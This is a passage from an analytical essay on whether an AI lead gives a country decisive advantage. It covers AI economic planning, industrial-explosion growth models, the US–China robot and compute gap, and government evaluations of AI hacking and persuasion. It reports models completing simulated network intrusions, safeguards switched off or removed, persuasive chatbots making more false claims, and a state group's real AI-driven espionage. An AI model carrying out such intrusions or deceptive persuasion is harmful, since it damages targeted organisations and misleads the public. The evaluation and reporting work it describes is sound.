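Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which ship has an empty hold this week or which machine is idle. Statistics leave this out because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, although hardly any of them know why.

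By 1967 Lange thought computers could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from the pre-electronic age. But he accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against real sales.

### What AI changes

The computing problem is largely gone. The planner's basic tool is the input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s and which records what each industry buys from every other. It leads to a simple equation:

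x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here *x* is the total output of each industry, *A* is the amount of each input needed per unit of output, *d* is what the planner wants to deliver to final users, and *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.1 units of steel and 0.3 units of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel. To deliver 100 units of steel, the country must produce about 119 units of steel and 36 of electricity. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, notes that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an issue. Hayek's objection is that somebody has to find the numbers in *A* and *d* and keep them up to date.

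Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can gather much of this local knowledge from sales records, sensors and transcripts of people at work. They model a firm in which either the headquarters or the local managers own the outlets. Central ownership comes out ahead whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where *N* is the number of outlets, *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of, λ is how many times more productive an investment becomes under central coordination, and α is the share of an investment's return that a manager could get alone. With 100 outlets, an α of one half and a headquarters that can follow only ten of them, coordination would have to multiply returns about 15 times. If AI allowed headquarters to follow all 100, a multiple of about 1.5 would be enough.

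The model assumes that managers' knowledge can move to headquarters, which Hayek denied. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could also move from headquarters to managers. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain does, and would need a headquarters less. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies.

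Other economists think relying on more data misses Hayek's point. Acemoglu (2023) stresses that markets create information as well as process it, because people find out what is worth making by trying. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, similarly argue that computation cannot replace competitive discovery. This objection would matter most during very fast growth, when last year's methods are a poor guide to this year's. Detailed American input-output tables take years to compile, and the latest covers 2017. AI could compile them much faster, but they would still lack the results of experiments nobody had tried.

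People also have reasons to mislead planners. A factory manager may hide spare capacity to avoid a higher target next year. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that villages needed, and millions starved. AI could check such reports against satellite images and electricity meters, and automated factories would have fewer managers with a reason to misreport. But a government with accurate information may still use it badly. Acemoglu points out that Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used that knowledge to extract as much grain as possible.

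Simulations have not resolved the dispute. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with a simulated market in an invented economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average score for welfare losses was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favoured the planner. The planner had access to the production table and the firms did not, about 41 per cent of sectors in a typical run had no firm at all, and the program set the planner's rights violations to zero.

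### Supply chains, mobilisation and research

A great power could gain from AI by using it to plan a supply chain, a war mobilisation or a research programme, without planning its whole economy. These are much easier to plan because the goal is known and market prices still exist outside the plan. Mises himself noted that state-owned enterprises could make economic calculations as long as private markets surrounded them.

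Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two examples from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies bought supplies at market prices and would have lost money if they had planned badly.

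In a mobilisation, the government decides what it wants, so planners don't have to discover what millions of consumers prefer. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board allocated steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian programmes while private firms did most of the manufacturing. In 1945 Leontief used his input-output tables to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could rearm.

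Research is harder to plan because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. The Manhattan Project therefore paid for several methods of producing bomb material at once. An AI that predicted results better, or ran more of the experiments itself, could reduce that expense.

These cases make it plausible that AI would help a country arm, but they don't show by how much. The gain from planning alone is also limited. If a war industry wastes a fifth of what it makes, perfect planning could raise useful output by 25 per cent, but only once. To outgrow a rival many times over, a country would need far more machines and workers.

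### The industrial explosion

Today a country can build more factories but cannot produce more workers to staff them, so most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. If AI and robots could do all the work, extra output would buy extra labour, and that labour would produce more output. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. The research organisation Forethought describes three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves, and finally manufacturers build things with atomic precision.

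A similar idea appears in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising economies outgrew the rest.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the possible speed from the 2017 American tables, which cover 402 industries. He assumed AI that can do any human job, but no new inventions. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With only one product, the calculation reduces to

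g = s(1 − a)/b

where *g* is yearly growth, *a* is the share of output that production uses up, including wear and tear, *b* is the amount of machinery and buildings that a unit of yearly output requires, and *s* is the share of the surplus that goes into expansion. If *a* and *b* are both one half and the owners reinvest everything, output doubles every year. If they reinvest half, it doubles in about 20 months. Binder's results for the full tables are much the same, and with construction delays the doubling time is still well under two years.

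Robots would be a small part of the cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate.

Binder has good data on what industries buy from one another but none for his central premise, that machines can replace people in nearly all physical production, because no economy has ever run that way. A report from his employer, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, described explosive growth by 2100 as "plausible but far from certain" and noted that growth of 30 per cent a year would be unprecedented. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, though Binder complains that they usually reach this view by assuming AI stops improving.

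### Bottlenecks

The slow start is the biggest obstacle for a country hoping to turn a short lead into dominance. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. An American lead of seven months, or even two years, would therefore begin during the slowest part of the explosion.

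Some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers from all the other jobs could move to it. Moving workers helps if the remaining task is simple, but less so if it takes years to learn, or if the delay comes from a safety test or a planning dispute that extra workers can't shorten.

Raw materials look like a weaker limit. Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Regulation could slow the process further, although Binder expects some government to allow it for the profits.

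The idea of robots building robots may be too simple. *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform production, but it describes manufacturing as an almost invisible and enormously complex infrastructure that humanoid robots would not reproduce just by replacing workers.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In ordinary growth, two economies expanding at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, which it illustrates with the equation

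Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y₀* is starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Take two economies of size 60 and 40 that don't trade, and set *k* at 0.001 so that they start by growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The larger one begins 1.5 times as big. After 10 years it is 2.25 times as big, and after 15 years 6 times. The equation then runs to infinity within two years, so physical limits would have to take over before that.

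Trade weakens the argument, because economies that trade grow more like a single unit. America produces about a quarter of world output, and other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks America might reach that share through its lead in AI, citing Britain, whose share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America and its allies already have more than half. The argument thus suits an alliance better than a single country, although members might fear that a smaller group within it would later outgrow the rest.

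Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it, buy products and reverse-engineer them, or train their own AI on the leader's. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. Their AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. It suggests that America and its allies might do this by extending the current export controls on chips.

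A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That could protect research inside a data centre, but it would not protect a robot the leader had already exported.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two economies start out equal. One grows at 30 per cent a year and the other at 5 per cent. After ten years the ratio between them is

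(1.30 / 1.05)¹⁰ ≈ 8.5

If the second economy learns to grow at 30 per cent after one year, the ratio is only 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24. If it takes two years, the ratio is about 1.53. In either case, the ratio then stays the same as long as both economies keep growing at 30 per cent.

| When the rival begins to grow as fast | Size ratio after ten years, leader growing 30% a year | Size ratio after ten years, leader doubling every year |
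|---|---|---|
| After 7 months | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| After 1 year | 1.24 | 1.9 |
| After 2 years | 1.53 | 3.6 |
| After 5 years | 2.9 | 25 |
| Not within ten years | 8.5 | 629 |

Binder estimates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would give the leader four times the rival's production. This is slightly higher than the 3.6 here because he leaves out the rival's ordinary growth. Four times the production would be a great advantage in a long conventional war, but the leader would reach that ratio only after the slow early years, and only if the rival gained nothing by copying. At 30 per cent growth, the rival would be far from helpless, because a lead of one or two years would leave it with between two thirds and four fifths of the leader's output.

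### China's starting position

The example assumes equal economies, but China starts ahead in much of what an industrial explosion would require. It produces a little under 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing by value, and America produces about 17 per cent. If American manufacturing grew at 30 per cent a year and Chinese manufacturing at 5 per cent, America would need more than two years to catch up.

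The gap in robots is wider. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent of them. America installed about 38,000, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The federation expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. If they grow by 10 per cent, American installations would have to double every year for nearly four years to catch up.

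China also generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, over twice as much as America. On Binder's schedule, America would need at least four years of an industrial explosion to reach China's current output.

These totals partly reflect China's size. America has more robots per manufacturing worker and ranks eighth in the world on that measure, while China has 166 per 10,000 workers, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of today's robots also repeat fixed movements, so the figures measure the capacity to make and install machines more than progress towards general-purpose robots. China would need advanced chips to run such robots, and chips are its main weakness.

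Still, Forethought raises the possibility that authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. A government that can override local objections to power lines and factories might build faster, though it might also build the wrong things, for the reasons Hayek gave.

### Jeffrey Ding and the importance of diffusion

Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* gives a historical reason to doubt that being first matters most. He argues that general-purpose technologies, those useful in almost every industry, change the balance of power mainly by spreading across an economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but America became the leading economic power after machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its industries. America had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. In the 1980s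 Japan did very well in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but America made wider use of computers.

Ding's argument may not favour China, which he has argued is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. The Chinese government's AI+ programme is meant to correct this weakness. The robot figures are mixed, since China installs more robots than any other country but has fewer per worker than America.

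His cases concern technologies that people had to learn to use, often over decades. Binder thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they could learn the job themselves. Adoption of today's AI has been fast. Goldfarb cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. But using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory, and nobody yet has data on how fast AI workers would spread through heavy industry.

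If Ding is right, a few months' lead in the best model matters much less than advocates of American leadership assume. Chips would still matter, because a country can't use AI in every factory and office without enough computing power to run it.

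## Controlled tests of AI hacking and AI persuasion

A lead in AI could bring benefits sooner in hacking and persuasion than in weapons or industry, because hacking and persuasion don't need new factories. Researchers can also measure both abilities in today's models. They can give a model a simulated network to break into and count the stages of the attack it completes, or have it argue with thousands of people and measure how far their opinions move. These tests show how quickly each ability is growing and give some idea of whether more computing power improves it.

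### How researchers test hacking

An attacker first has to find a flaw in software, then write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Taking over a whole organisation usually means doing this on one machine after another. Researchers test these skills separately because an AI model may be good at one and poor at another.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking since 2023, sorts its challenges into four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. In other tests, the model must write a working exploit for a known flaw. ExploitBench,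 from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Long attacks are hard because errors accumulate. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, it would finish all 32 steps 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. A modest gain in skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete an attack.

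### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a test range called The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

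AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a steadier measure of progress. It estimates the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Results from METR, a research organisation that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply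 a doubling time of 4.2 months.

The measure has since reached its limit, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, so its figures understate what the models can do with more tokens.

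### Was Mythos a leap?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. In other words, it reached in April 2026 a level that the trend would have reached around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. (This is a lead over the expected pace of AI progress, and its similarity to the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models is a coincidence.)

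The sceptics' view was reasonable. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored nearly full marks, so the difference between them only became clear on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench.

Epoch's index mostly measures the writing of exploits, and the evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected companies Mythos Preview to check their own software, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, says even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the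 flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

Curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

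If cheap and older models can find software flaws, then both Chinese hackers and the people who defend American networks can use them to do so. The American advantage would then lie mainly in turning flaws into working attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy, so it built harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. A model has to take administrative control of the research division's computers, and it receives no other guidance.

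AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of this cybersecurity simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Succeeding 12 times out of 12 is very unlikely to be luck, though it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in five. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

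Irregular, a security company that tests models for the AI labs, also found a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its FrontierCyber test, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The test partly fills the gap Epoch identified in June, when every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code had become too easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 on the hard ones. Neither model solved any elite challenges. Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

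Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests AI models on complete cyberattacks. Epoch lists scores of 29 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GPT-6 Astra scored 59 per cent.

### Kimi K3 and the Chinese models

Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They gave Kimi K3 the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and ten attempts at The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and compared it with the American models that are best at hacking.

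The largest gap was in writing exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

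The gap was smaller on the simulated network, where Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once.

| Model | Average steps completed on The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China, June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US, February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (China, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (US, April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Best American models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

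On this range, Kimi K3 falls between an American model from February and one from April, which puts it three to five months behind. That is close to other estimates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Late that year, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, especially in hacking.

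A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the leader can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The gap looks larger on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits and its rivals averaged 20. AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag it found doesn't predict how soon Chinese developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

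UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based the model's overall rating on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten is also weak evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to 45 per cent. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models in general, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

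The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which in the public versions block many requests for help with hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal or a small state might therefore get more use out of a weaker Chinese model than a stronger American one, particularly since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The Chinese model may also cost less. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027.

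### How test networks differ from defended ones

In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, and the designers have built in a route to its goal. No security staff are watching, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm. AISI concludes that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended companies once it is inside their networks. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

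Zero Energy partly addresses this objection, since it has realistic controls and automatic protection on its machines. But it has no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The testers turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in a simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network is small, has no real users and runs entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.

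Haigh wrote that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security he commonly sees. He adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

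The premise of decisive advantage requires much more than this. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that cripples much of an adversary's armed forces. An attacker would have to enter military networks, some of which have no connection to the internet, stay hidden there for months, and then disable many systems at a chosen moment before anyone could repair them. No published test covers any of this. The tests also measure attack almost exclusively, and only one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index concerns defence. Yet a country with better AI could use it to repair its own software, and a rival could do the same a few months later. How much hacking power a lead confers depends on the balance between attack and defence, which nobody has measured.

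### Randomised trials of persuasion

To test AI persuasion, researchers randomly assign people either to talk with an AI that argues for a position or to join a control group, and then compare the two groups' opinions. *Science* and *Nature* published major trials of this kind in the same week of December 2025.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A model simply instructed to persuade moved opinion by about 8 points on this scale. The most persuasive setup, which combined several techniques, moved opinion by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points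 among people who had disagreed at the start. A discussion with GPT-4o was about 40 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. Conversations about conspiracy theories may have more lasting effects. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. But the model in that trial was arguing for the truth, and the effects of a foreign government's propaganda may not last as long.

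In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's preferences in real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before that year's presidential election. On a 100-point scale, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the two previous American elections. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

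American voters had firm opinions about both candidates, which probably explains the smaller effect. People seem easier to persuade on questions they have thought less about, such as many of the 707 issues in the British trial. A shift of a few points also doesn't necessarily change a person's vote. For example, a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

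Both teams found that the models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told a model not to use facts, and it became far less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated about 81 per cent accurate, but the most persuasive models were less accurate. When they instructed a version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

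### Where persuasiveness comes from

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their trial to separate the effect of a model's size, measured by the compute used in its initial training, from the effects of later training and instructions. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4.5, one of the largest available in early 2025.

| Change | Approximate gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
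|---|---|
| Ten times more compute in basic training | 1.6 |
| Further training to choose the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use as many facts as possible | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, apparently with the same basic training but different later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a slightly larger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Later training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that can run on a single good computer, became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o after training specifically for persuasion.

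An earlier trial had a similar result. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

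The small effect of tailoring is more surprising, because many people fear that AI will learn each voter's weaknesses. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 900 people, gave some support to that fear. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, sex, politics and a few other details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the debates that did not end in a tie. Without these details it did about as well as the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample and tried several methods of tailoring, so their result deserves more weight. But neither team gave its models the detailed personal records that a government might hold.

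### What a compute lead buys

More compute helps a model hack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on AISI's two ranges with different token budgets. Performance rose log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress, and it did not level off.

That finding concerns the compute a model uses during an attack, where America's advantage in chips gives it only a limited edge. America has about five times China's computing power. On a log-linear curve, a fivefold increase in compute brings 70 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase, and America would get that much only if it devoted the same share of its chips to hacking as China did. A single attack is also cheap. At $168 each, ten thousand runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would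 cost $1.7 million, which any government with an intelligence service could easily afford.

Having the better model matters more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time and its successor succeeded every time, so the budget for one attack is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an attacker with the older model. If compute largely determines who trains the best model first (the third premise), a lead in chips becomes a lead in hacking. The tests are consistent with this but can't establish it, because each new model combines more compute with better algorithms and more practice at long tasks, and the tests measure only the combined result. The second version of Mythos Preview doubled the first one's success rate on The Last Ones without being a new model, so later training clearly matters in hacking too.

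A fivefold lead in training compute would bring little advantage in persuasion, much less than in hacking. On the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would make a model 1.1 points more persuasive. Simply instructing a model to use more facts adds twice as much, and China can do this as easily as America can.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can check its own hacking. An exploit either works or fails, usually within seconds, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Checking persuasion requires responses from people, which are inconsistent as well as slow and expensive to collect. Greater skill may also achieve less in persuasion, because a person who hears an excellent argument may still disagree, whereas the right sequence of steps gives an attacker full access to a locked computer.

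One weakness of the persuasion trend is that it comes from models of 2024 and early 2025, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any model tested, and it might find ways of persuading people that don't occur in a nine-minute chat. The trials offer no evidence for such an ability, so an advocate who relies on it has to argue for it on other grounds.

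### Attention, trust and repeated exposure

Persuasion trials solve the hardest problem of an influence operation in advance, because they pay people to listen. A foreign government would have to find its audience first. Its effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

If a campaign got 1 per cent of a country's adults to have a conversation that moved their opinions by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the effect lasted a month, average opinion would have moved by 0.04 points at the end of that month. A better model can make each conversation more persuasive, but an operation that reaches few people will still achieve very little.

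In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 10,417 people. Chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people who were exposed to them. Including the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot, they estimated that each persuaded voter would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged that campaigns could expand their ordinary methods much more easily, since few voters will seek out a political argument with a chatbot.

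People may also be less trusting outside a trial. Trial participants deal with a university and have little reason to suspect a hostile government. A foreign government that runs a persuasion campaign openly starts at a disadvantage, and if it hides its role, it risks losing its audience if exposed. None of these trials tested officials or other elites, whom a foreign power might most want to influence and who have their own advisers and interests.

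The real effect could be larger or smaller than the trials suggest. Most participants had one conversation and heard one side. In an election or an international crisis, people also hear the opposing case from friends, journalists and perhaps another AI, and the effects may partly cancel. But someone who talks to the same assistant every day for a year might come to trust it far more than a trial participant would. The companies that run popular assistants already have the attention that influence operations struggle to get. Any American advantage in persuasion would more likely come from the worldwide use of American assistants than from the number of chips behind them.

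## Recorded cyber operations and influence campaigns that used AI

Tests on simulated networks and paid volunteers show what AI can do under favourable conditions. Governments have also been using it against real targets, and since 2024 the companies that sell the models have published accounts of operations they detected. These accounts are better evidence of what AI changes in practice, but they omit users who went undetected.

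### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

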